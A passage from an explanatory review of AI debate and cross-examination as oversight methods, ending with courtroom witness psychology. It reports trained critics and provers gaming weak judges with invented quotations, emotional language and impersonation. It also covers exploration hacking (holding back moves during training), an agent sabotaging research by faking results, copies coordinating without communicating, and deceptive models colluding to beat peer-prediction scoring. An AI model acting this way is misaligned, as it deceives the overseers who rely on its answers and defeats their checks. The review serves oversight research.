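Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem on its own. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round did not help the normal judge.

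The arguments got worse. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice replied in bold type and capital letters and accused him of dishonesty. Yet the judge examined the mathematics more closely with her reply than without it.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics gave an honest opinion, and rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict. Rebuttals probably matter more when the critic makes things up and the judge can't tell. If so, tests with untrained critics will underestimate how many rounds a debate needs.

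### Better answers, worse verdicts

A smaller experiment, posted on a forum in 2026, had a less encouraging result. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to play both proposer and critic on school competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They tested one version with a single critique and another in which the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again. In both, the proposer ended up more accurate than without a critic, but less accurate than when trained on correct answers.

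But the judge became less accurate. In the longer version, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use emotional language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It had also learned to agree with the proposer until the last turn, then attack when the proposer could no longer reply. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the same thing happened more slowly.

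The proposer's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose that 70% of the solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 77% of the time. Later, the critic's objections lead it to accept only 20% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct 42.5% of the time. Right solutions still earn more reward on average, so training still favours them. But the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, and if it reaches zero, the reward will no longer favour right solutions.

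The evidence is limited because each curve comes from one run and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison without a critic. They suggest penalizing the critic for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would work or the critic would find another trick.

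### Selection instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research organisation Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes many answers and a program keeps the one the judge rates highest. The more answers the program can choose from, the more strongly it selects for what the judge favours, although the model's weights never change.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to about 52,500 pieces of text and cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covers only 28 questions. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave each exchange a score. The researchers could then work out afterwards what would happen with more or less selection on either side. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the probability that the program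 picks the one ranked *k* from *n* random draws is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, and the top five together have a 65% chance.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solutions less accurate, even though the judge accepted more of them. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of coloured-grid puzzles, but lowered it on proofs written in Lean, where letting the proposer think for longer helped more than debate did.

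Surprisingly, choosing the most damaging of several critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. On this evidence, much of the benefit comes from using several ordinary critiques rather than from a critic that tries to win.

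One programming problem shows how a critique can win for the wrong reason. The proposer's program used a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a network. Two critics tested the formula on three points in a line, starting in the middle. The formula gives 6, but the true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The first critic miscalculated the true value as 6 and found no error in this case. The second miscalculated it as 4 and correctly concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

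### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. Stronger models supplied ground-truth labels for the subclaims, and the estimator learned directly from them.

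Training had very little effect. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% even though it had access to the story. The prover's subclaims often had little relevance to the claim they were meant to support. The prover behaved almost the same as the untrained model, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero.

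Guan and Hou's measurements don't support their conclusion that there is a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn, or the description in their abstract of agents that exploit weaknesses in the estimator. The prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit much, and the models may have been too small to split a question about a long story into sensible parts. Guan and Hou also used shallow debates and never tested obfuscated arguments, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theorem. It is still discouraging that the estimator learned so little with help that no real overseer could provide.

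### Where the results conflict

| Experiment | Judge | The critic | Answers | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Trained, at most 150 words | Better, then stable | Stable for much longer |
| Forum experiment | Llama 3.1 8B | Trained, no penalty for length | Better | Much worse |
| Arcadia Alignment | Qwen3.6-35B | Selected, not trained | Better in most cases | Less open to hacking |
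| Guan and Hou | Stronger models | Gives probabilities | No clear change | Not measured |

The judge in DeepMind's experiment remained reliable, while the one in the forum experiment did not. The word limit is the most likely reason, because DeepMind's critic also dominated the game when it could write as much as it liked. Kenton and colleagues suggest another reason: the Qwen model could solve most of its problems at the start, so it had less mathematics to learn and more to gain from persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B was also a weaker judge. Giving the critic the last word can't fully explain the difference, since Bob also had it in DeepMind's main experiment. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

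When the critic dominated, the accuracy of the answers collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit but kept rising in the forum experiment. The forum runs may have ended before the judge's verdicts lost all their value.

Results conflict more sharply on whether the critic has to learn at all. Arcadia Alignment got nearly the full benefit from an ordinary, prompted critic. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that training both sides together is essential. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, while DeepMind trained Alice. Best-of-N selection can only choose among answers the original model would have written anyway, and it starts afresh with each question. A model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, as Alice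 did by impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to object. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions. DeepMind reports its test of fixed critics in a single sentence, without figures, so the question remains open.

A computer can check the answers to all of these tasks. DeepMind's researchers expect models to increasingly judge work such as open-ended research, where no such check exists and a persuasive wrong answer may be much harder to expose.

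### What a safety argument would need

None of these studies reports that a developer has used debate to train a released model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at UK AISI, works out what a developer who did so would have to show. In the sketch, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument that it won't do so rests on four claims:

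1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a model avoids certain moves during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, Bob might know a decisive objection to Alice's argument and never raise it. The debates would then look settled even though better play was possible. The sketch therefore requires some guarantee that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but according to the sketch, nobody knows how to get one.

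One way to check whether Alice is holding back is to freeze her and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't, but this works only if Bob isn't holding back either. DeepMind ran a related check by matching each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the training. This suggests that training had converged, but not that it had found the best strategies.

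For the second claim, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, but this method loses some true answers that have no stable argument. The claim also depends on judges making few systematic errors, and the success of long-winded critics shows how hard that is to achieve.

The third claim depends on continuing the debates after release. Other copies of the agent would challenge its actions, and the company would keep training it on the verdicts. DeepMind's plan to keep only Alice's first answer lacks this safeguard, although its researchers mention that a developer could sometimes run the full debate as a check.

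The fourth claim is why the sketch can tolerate some errors. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions per session, that 0.1% of them are bad, and that successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. A session then has one bad action on average, and if bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one session is about 1 in 9 million. Because the sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as it could be, nobody has to determine which errors are deliberate.

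The argument's weak point is its assumption that bad actions in different sessions are independent. Over 1,000 sessions, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent that held back in most sessions could commit ten in each of the other 100. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination. According to the sketch, though, copies of one system might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. The argument also doesn't apply where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

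The sketch counts any incorrect answer as an error. By that standard, DeepMind's model had an error rate of about 25% on its competition problems even at its peak. At that rate, a session of 1,000 actions would contain about 250 errors. Most of the model's errors were presumably honest mistakes on hard questions, but an overseer who can't check the answers can't tell them from sabotage. UK AISI's researchers acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

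## Cross-examining a model about its own statements

An overseer who can't verify a model's answer directly can ask it related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If the original answer is false, the model may still answer some questions about its implications correctly, and those correct answers can contradict the original one.

An octahedron is a solid with eight triangular faces and six corners. Cohen and colleagues report a case in which a model claimed that it has eight corners. The examiner asked how many corners an octahedron has, and the model again said eight and added that three edges meet at each of them. Simply repeating the question achieved nothing. Suppose the examiner had also asked how many faces and how many edges the solid has, and the model had correctly answered eight and twelve. For any solid of this kind,

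$$\text{corners} + \text{faces} = \text{edges} + 2$$

but 8 + 8 is 16 and 12 + 2 is 14. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, although the formula doesn't show which. The examiner needs to know the formula but nothing about octahedra.

Cross-examination fails to expose a model's mistakes if they are consistent with each other. For example, a model that had confused octahedrons with cubes might say that an octahedron has eight corners with three edges meeting at each, six faces, and twelve edges. These answers correctly describe a cube, so they don't contradict each other, and they satisfy Euler's formula that corners plus faces equals edges plus two (8 + 6 = 12 + 2).

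### The 2023 experiments

*LM vs LM*, by Cohen and colleagues, used 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. The models were GPT-3, the 2023 version of ChatGPT and the small open model LLaMA-7B, all now obsolete. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own claims, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA's. Examinations averaged six or seven questions. In 9% to 15% of cases, the examiner reached no clear verdict, and the researchers counted the claim as rejected.

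When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT withdrew only 18% to 36% of its false claims. Cross-examining it three times and taking the majority vote led it to reject 76% to 84% of them. Of all the claims it rejected under cross-examination, 82% to 87% were false.

It is less clear how much the follow-up questions helped. Cohen and colleagues report that without them, GPT-3's F1 score for detecting false claims on one dataset dropped from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 comes from a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups was also a single examination, almost all of the drop comes from losing the vote.

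The researchers also asked the models to invent wrong answers, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of the wrong answers it invented, a higher share than of its ordinary mistakes. It probably knew many of the right answers and had no instruction to defend the wrong ones during the examination, whereas a model trying to deceive its examiner would have a reason to defend them.

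To see why examinations failed, Cohen and colleagues read 96 of them. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one more false answer during the questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model held a large, consistent set of false facts. Wrong answers could also lead the examiner to reject a true claim, and they occurred in 45% of the cases where it did so.

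These experiments don't show whether an examiner caught a false claim by detecting a contradiction or by already having the right answer, as ChatGPT often would when it questioned the weaker LLaMA. Only the ability to detect contradictions would help an overseer who doesn't know the answer.

### Building questions from an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* leaves less of the questioning to a language model. The program first breaks the original question and the model's explanation into statements of three parts, such as "Sikh person, was, handing out flyers". It then looks for four patterns, in this order:

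1. A statement in the question leads on to one in the explanation.
2. The same person appears in a statement from each.
3. One of the possible answers appears in a statement from the explanation.
4. One of the possible answers appears in a statement from the question.

A language model turns the match into a yes-or-no question. The expected answer depends on the pattern and on whether the statements contain a negation.

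In the paper's example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. The question is "Who is giving?" The model explains that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then picks the Sikh guest. One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving items, and the expected reply is yes. Another is whether donating items is giving, and the expected reply is no, presumably because the model picked the other guest. These two replies are hard to reconcile because the model's explanation doesn't support its answer, and the program has no direct check for that kind of mismatch.

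The researchers tested the method on 20 explanations by an older model, Flan-UL2. Three people rated each follow-up question. For full marks, it had to be a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction, and it had to come with the right expected reply. The best version of the method was supposed to produce 40 questions. At least two raters gave full marks to 18, another 10 were flawed, and the program produced no usable output in the other 12 cases. Llama 3 without the program was supposed to produce 60 questions. It produced 23 good ones and 33 flawed ones, and failed 4 times.

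On its own, Llama 3 wrote slightly more good questions per explanation, but also many more bad ones. The bad ones matter because a question with the wrong expected reply can make a consistent model look inconsistent, whereas software can easily discard a failed attempt. The experiment measured only the quality of the questions, not how many false explanations they would expose.

Even a perfect set of questions would not catch every false explanation. A model may choose an answer because of a stereotype, then consistently defend it with a more respectable reason. *Cross-Examiner* therefore treats consistency as separate from *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

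### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes and Christiano, who described the obfuscated arguments problem, added cross-examination to debate after running debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. The debates were about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by changing what they meant by a word.

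For example, the four primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each count is defensible on its own, but the total includes 5 twice.

The honest side can ask a copy that hasn't seen the attack what "between" means, as with "office" in the lease case. If the copy's answer excludes 5 from "between 5 and 10", the honest side attacks the second part. If the answer includes the end points in both ranges, the honest side attacks the addition. If several copies disagree, the honest side can show the judge their answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the debaters quote from it.

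The method relies on the honest side predicting the copies' answers. Barnes and Christiano assume it can do this because both debaters are copies of one model. But a debater that has focused on its own case may not know what its opponent would say about the opposing case. A dishonest debater could also ask a question so obscure that even honest copies would give different answers. Copies might refuse to commit to an answer, though the judge could then stop their side from relying on the disputed claim later.

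Barnes and Christiano found the method promising in several debates but had not measured its effect on judges' accuracy. They also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium, because debaters gain from being unpredictable to their opponents while agreeing with their own copies. That could make training unstable.

### Two provers in separate rooms

The theory behind questioning copies separately is older than AI debate. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) studied a verifier with limited computing power who questions two untrusted provers with unlimited computing power. They compared the provers to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi. The provers may agree on a complete strategy and share a list of random numbers beforehand. Once the questioning starts, they can't communicate, and neither can see what the verifier asks the other.

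With one prover, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as in the basic theorem about debate. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that two provers extend this to NEXP, a result usually written as MIP = NEXP. NEXP contains problems whose "yes" answers can have exponentially long certificates, too long for the verifier to read.

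The verifier can treat such a certificate as a huge table and ask about a few entries. A single prover could make up each entry to suit the questions so far. To prevent this, the verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the other. The other prover hears only that question, so it can't adapt its answer to the rest. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the provers would disagree on just one, each round has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing them. After 300 rounds, the probability that they escape is

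$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

This forces the provers to stick to one table, but the table could be false. Babai and colleagues deal with that by having the provers encode the certificate in polynomials, so that a few random checks are likely to reveal a false claim. Similarly, two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier compares them at a point picked at random from 1,000, they differ with a probability of at least 99.9%. Much of the proof consists of a test that the table has this algebraic structure, or nearly so.

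Copies of a language model share weights, which act much like a strategy agreed on in advance. The theorem allows such a strategy, so the copies don't have to be independent, but they must have no way to communicate during the questioning. An operator would have to give them separate contexts and prevent them from exchanging information through files, tools or the timing of messages.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to claims in ordinary language, because nobody knows how to encode them so that one falsehood shows up almost everywhere. A false account of a business meeting can be true in every detail except who approved a payment, and random questions about the meeting will mostly miss that detail. A person also has to judge whether two descriptions of the same event conflict, whereas the verifier in the proof can check exactly which answers are compatible.

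Copies of a model can give matching false answers without planning to. If the model has learned the wrong date for an event, both copies will probably give that date. Keeping them apart stops them from adjusting their answers to match, but it doesn't stop them from repeating an error they both learned.

### Scoring answers against each other

An overseer can also compare the answers of several models without questioning any of them. *Peer prediction* is a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely model T was to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads model S's answer to the same question and makes a new estimate. S's score is

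$$\log P(\text{T's answer} \mid \text{S's answer}) - \log P(\text{T's answer})$$

If S's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, S scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, S scores about −0.69. Each model's final score is its average over all pairings.

The method does not require anyone to know the right answer. It relies on the idea that a model that has solved a tricky problem can help the expert predict where others will go wrong, while a confused answer is little help in predicting a better one. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all models share the same background beliefs, no model can expect to gain by lying when the others answer honestly. They also prove that this holds approximately for models with different beliefs, provided that the pool is large and varied.

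In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about a sixtieth of its size (135 million parameters). The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times.

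Other results from Qiu and colleagues are less impressive. When they compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model on individual questions, the honest version scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The choice of expert also matters, since with a 7-billion-parameter expert, individual wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones.

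The theorem doesn't cover models that lie together. With four copies of Llama and a similar-sized expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when half the copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. This is a serious weakness if the participants are copies, because if one tends to lie about a subject, the others may too. The theorem also defines "honest" as reporting what a model believes, even if the belief is false. If every copy has the same false belief, reporting it helps the expert predict the other copies' answers, so a false answer can still score well.

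*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a simpler scheme in which each model ranks all the anonymized answers to a question, including its own. Models that share a misconception may still all rank the same false answer first.

### How much a consistent answer is worth

Cohen and colleagues' results on one collection of short factual statements suggest that surviving questioning is useful evidence that a claim is true. Of ChatGPT's claims, 81% were true. The examiner rejected 76% of the false claims and, judging by the reported precision, about 3% of the true ones. Only about 6% of the claims it accepted were false, compared with 19% before the questioning.

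But ChatGPT was not deliberately keeping its answers consistent. Suppose a more consistent model makes just as many false claims, and the examiner rejects only 20% of them, while still rejecting 3% of the true ones. About 61% of the rejected claims would be false, so a rejection would still be a strong warning. Of the accepted claims, 16% would be false, only slightly below the 19% without questioning.

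Training could produce such a model. If developers reward a model for surviving cross-examination, it can earn the reward by answering correctly or by keeping its false answers consistent with each other. More questions of the same kind won't reveal which it is doing, so the examiner would have to compare some answers with something outside the model, such as a document, a measurement or, for the octahedron, the solid itself.

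## What courts and psychology show about examining human witnesses

Cross-examination comes from the courtroom, where it has a high reputation. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The US Supreme Court cited his view in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981) when it held that cross-examination was an adequate test of an eyewitness's identification. Psychologists have since tested that view and found poor results for witnesses who tell the truth.

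### What the questioner wants

In an adversarial trial, where two parties present opposing cases, the side that calls a witness first asks for the witness's account, and then the other side's lawyer cross-examines. According to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), the cross-examining lawyer wants the witness to agree to facts that help the lawyer's case, and wants to discredit whatever hurts it. The questions may expose a lie, a mistaken memory, a bias such as a grudge, or a limit of perception, such as a street too dark for anyone to recognise a face. In 26 transcripts of child abuse trials, lawyers suggested that the child had an ulterior motive in 65% of cases and had mistaken the abuser's identity in over a third.

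Neither aim is to find out what happened. A lawyer has as much reason to discredit a truthful witness as a lying one, and so does an AI debater who has to argue for the wrong answer. Legal manuals therefore recommend leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?"). They warn against open questions because the witness might say something damaging.

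### Truthful witnesses change correct answers

In a 2003 experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child about the visit and finished with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later, an interviewer tried to talk the child out of all four answers, whether they were right or wrong. For example, the interviewer would say that the child hadn't really tried on handcuffs and that someone had told the child to say they had.

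Of the children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and their final answers were no better than chance, even among children whose first answers had all been right. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with 9- and 10-year-olds, the older children were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

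The style of questioning caused most of the loss in accuracy. In a later experiment, children who simply heard the original questions again also became less accurate, but the loss was several times greater among children who were cross-examined. The children still remembered the visit. In another experiment, someone asked the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. The person asking had been on the visit with the children, which may have made it easier for them to stick to the truth.

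In transcripts of real trials, 75% of abuse complainants aged 5 to 13 also changed at least part of their testimony under cross-examination. Nobody knows how many of those changes were corrections, which is why the laboratory experiments are needed.

Adults resist cross-examination better, but still not well. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed people a video of a staged crime and took a statement from each. Before giving their statements, half the participants discussed the video with another participant and picked up false details. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, having been told that changes to four particular points would help the client. Of the witnesses, 73% changed at least one of the four points, though nobody changed all of them, and the accuracy of their statements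 fell by 26%. After cross-examination, witnesses who had never heard the false details were no longer more accurate than those who had.

Another experiment shows that questioning can lower accuracy even when it changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. In an online study, 151 adults watched a narrated series of pictures of a theft and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later, they answered a second set of questions, mostly courtroom-style, about the same details. They changed 53.1% of their wrong answers and 31.9% of their right ones. But most of their first answers had been right, so they lost 724 right answers and corrected only 369 wrong ones, and accuracy fell from about 77% to 65%.

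If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the witness changes a share *c* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, accuracy changes by

$$w(1-a) - ca$$

This is positive only if *a* is below *w*/(*w* + *c*), which here is 0.531/0.850, or about 62%. At the same rates of change, the questioning would have made witnesses who were right half the time more accurate, and those who were right three quarters of the time less accurate.

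The courtroom style may not have caused this loss. Thirty other people got plain questions both times, and their accuracy still fell from 73% to 65%. Some of the "wrong" answers were also misunderstandings. For example, someone who remembered blue lockers and said yes to a question like "Is it not right that they were blue?" was marked wrong. Leading questions did no harm on average. In a follow-up with 352 adults, people who had correctly rejected a false suggestion then read that most others had accepted it, and they gave in only 13 times out of 255. Written questions after a few days are much easier to resist than a barrister's questions in person after four weeks.

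These witnesses were all trying to be accurate. Psychologists have studied lying witnesses far less, although Wigmore's claim is mainly about them. Fogliati and Bussey, in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, coached some children to report a misdeed they hadn't seen and others to deny one they had. A third group saw the misdeed and got no coaching. Most of the coached children lied at first. More of them told the truth about the misdeed under cross-examination than when the plain questions were repeated, as Wigmore would have predicted. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

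### Judging who is right

A court can tolerate some wavering if the judge or jury can tell which version is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. A separate analysis of 108 studies found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students.

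An accuracy of 54% makes people's judgments look more useful than they are if most people tell the truth. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. At the same rates of accuracy for lies and truths, people would correctly call 47 of the lies lies, but they would also reject 351 of the 900 true statements, so only 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies. They would be right 60% of the time overall, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind, because the original experiments nearly always used equal numbers of lies and truths.

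*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses a common explanation, that people have false ideas about how liars behave. If so, watching a witness closely won't help much without something to compare the testimony with. The 54% figure is therefore a poor forecast for judges of AI debates, who read arguments and often see verified quotations.

Cross-examination might still help an observer if it brought out the relevant facts. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested this with witnesses who had picked either the right suspect or the wrong person. Some were then told that their choice was correct. Such feedback strongly affects witnesses. In a 1998 experiment they describe, 352 people watched security footage of a gunman and then chose from photographs that didn't include him. Those who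 were told "Good. You identified the actual suspect" became surer of their mistaken choice, and remembered having had a better view of the gunman and having paid more attention.

Under cross-examination, most witnesses in the 2022 experiment admitted that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered, but such an admission doesn't show what the memory was like before the feedback. The 128 people who judged the testimony were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones if they had seen the cross-examination than if they had seen only the first account.

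Some of the evidence is positive. In a 1988 experiment, Turtle and Wells questioned children and adults about a film of an abduction. Witnesses of every age were less accurate under cross-examination, but mock jurors worked out what had happened in the film better from the cross-examination than from the first questioning. However, in a more recent experiment, adults who watched children give true and false reports did about as well as chance, classifying 49.4% of the reports correctly after direct examination and 52.3% after cross-examination.

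Observers seem to take pressure on a witness into account. When mock jurors read about a child who withdrew an allegation, the conviction rate dropped significantly only if the lawyer had asked fair, age-appropriate questions. This is sensible, because a retraction made under confusing questions is weak evidence about whether the allegation was true. Observers therefore need to see the questions as well as the answers.

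Preparing for questions can also make testimony more misleading. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe an experiment in which a mock prosecutor told some witnesses to rehearse for a hostile cross-examination. Among witnesses who had identified the wrong person, those who rehearsed became more confident than those who didn't. In other experiments, repeated questioning about an incident raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

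### Witnesses who compare notes

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse a woman of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately and asks each which tree it was. One says mastic and the other says oak. They had agreed on the accusation but not on the tree, and neither could copy the other's answer.

Honest witnesses also distort each other's accounts. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two people in each pair different versions of a video of a crime, each containing items the other person could not have seen. Both believed they had watched the same video. Some pairs then discussed it before everyone wrote down, alone, what they remembered. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one item they had only heard about. People aged 60 to 80 were no more prone to this than people aged 18 to 30.

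An investigator who compared the two accounts might take their agreement on such an item as confirmation, although only one person had seen it. Just hearing whom another witness chose can also mislead a witness. In a 1994 experiment, pairs of witnesses to a staged theft tried separately to identify the thief from photographs that did not show him. Those who heard that their partner had chosen the same person became more confident in their mistake.

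American federal courts deal with part of this problem through Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a party asks, the court must send witnesses out of the room so that they can't hear each other testify. The rule exempts some people, including the parties and anyone whose presence is essential to a claim or defence.

It was long unclear whether an order excluding a witness from the courtroom also prohibited the witness from reading the transcript or hearing about the testimony from a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) resolved this, effective 1 December 2023. An exclusion order by itself now covers only the courtroom, but the judge can also prohibit others from telling excluded witnesses about the testimony and prohibit the witnesses from looking it up. Michel argues in an article on celebrity trials that phones have made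 these additional orders more important, because witnesses can now watch a trial, or hours of commentary on it, wherever they are.

The rule stops witnesses from adjusting their accounts to what others say at trial, but it doesn't undo the effects of conversations they had before. In the experiment by Gabbert and colleagues, participants picked up memories from each other in the same session as the video, so separating them at a trial months later would not have removed those memories.

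### Two advocates or one investigator

In inquisitorial legal systems, the judge leads the inquiry instead of relying on a contest between the parties. The contrast with adversarial systems is less sharp in practice than in theory. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) call it a mistake to think that continental European courts differ from American ones because continental judges gather the facts and evidence. They say the real differences are in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is and how witnesses are questioned. Comparing the two pure types is still useful because AI debate is purely adversarial, and the economic models show what it depends on.

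In a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, an interested party can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. That party may reveal everything, even without an opponent, if the other side treats withheld evidence as a bad sign. Suppose a buyer knows that a car dealer has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 10. A dealer with a 10 shows it to avoid suspicion. The buyer then assumes that a dealer who withholds the certificate has a 9 at best, so dealers with a 9 show theirs too, and so on down to the lowest score.

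An opponent helps when the buyer doesn't know what to ask for. If the buyer has never heard of inspection certificates, a dealer whose certificate shows a 3 will keep quiet, but a rival dealer who has a copy will produce it. Competition can therefore make up for the judge's ignorance if someone who has the evidence gains by showing it and the judge can verify it. It fails if both sides prefer to hide the same fact.

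Lawyers can also find new evidence, and Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) who would look hardest for it. Suppose a company must decide whether to enlarge a factory, shrink it or leave it alone. It pays an investigator a bonus only if the evidence leads to a change. The investigator has a 40% chance of finding good evidence for enlarging and, independently, a 40% chance of finding equally good evidence for shrinking. If the investigator finds both, they cancel out and the factory stays as it is.

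An investigator who already plans to search for evidence on one side gains little by searching on the other too. The investigator gains the bonus when only the second search succeeds (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%) but loses it when both succeed (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), so the second search raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points. For an advocate who is paid only if the company shrinks the factory, searching raises the chance by the full 24 points. The company can therefore get both searches for smaller bonuses by hiring two advocates. The same reasoning supports DeepMind's use of Bob, since Alice has no reason to look for her own mistakes if she is rewarded only when the judge accepts her answer.

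A judge can also learn from what advocates fail to produce. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. Even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, hearing the parties is better, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence. Suppose a seller could prove that a sound part was sound 80% of the time, and a buyer could prove that a faulty part was faulty 30% of the time. Neither proves anything, and the arbitrator had started out undecided. The probability that the part was faulty is then

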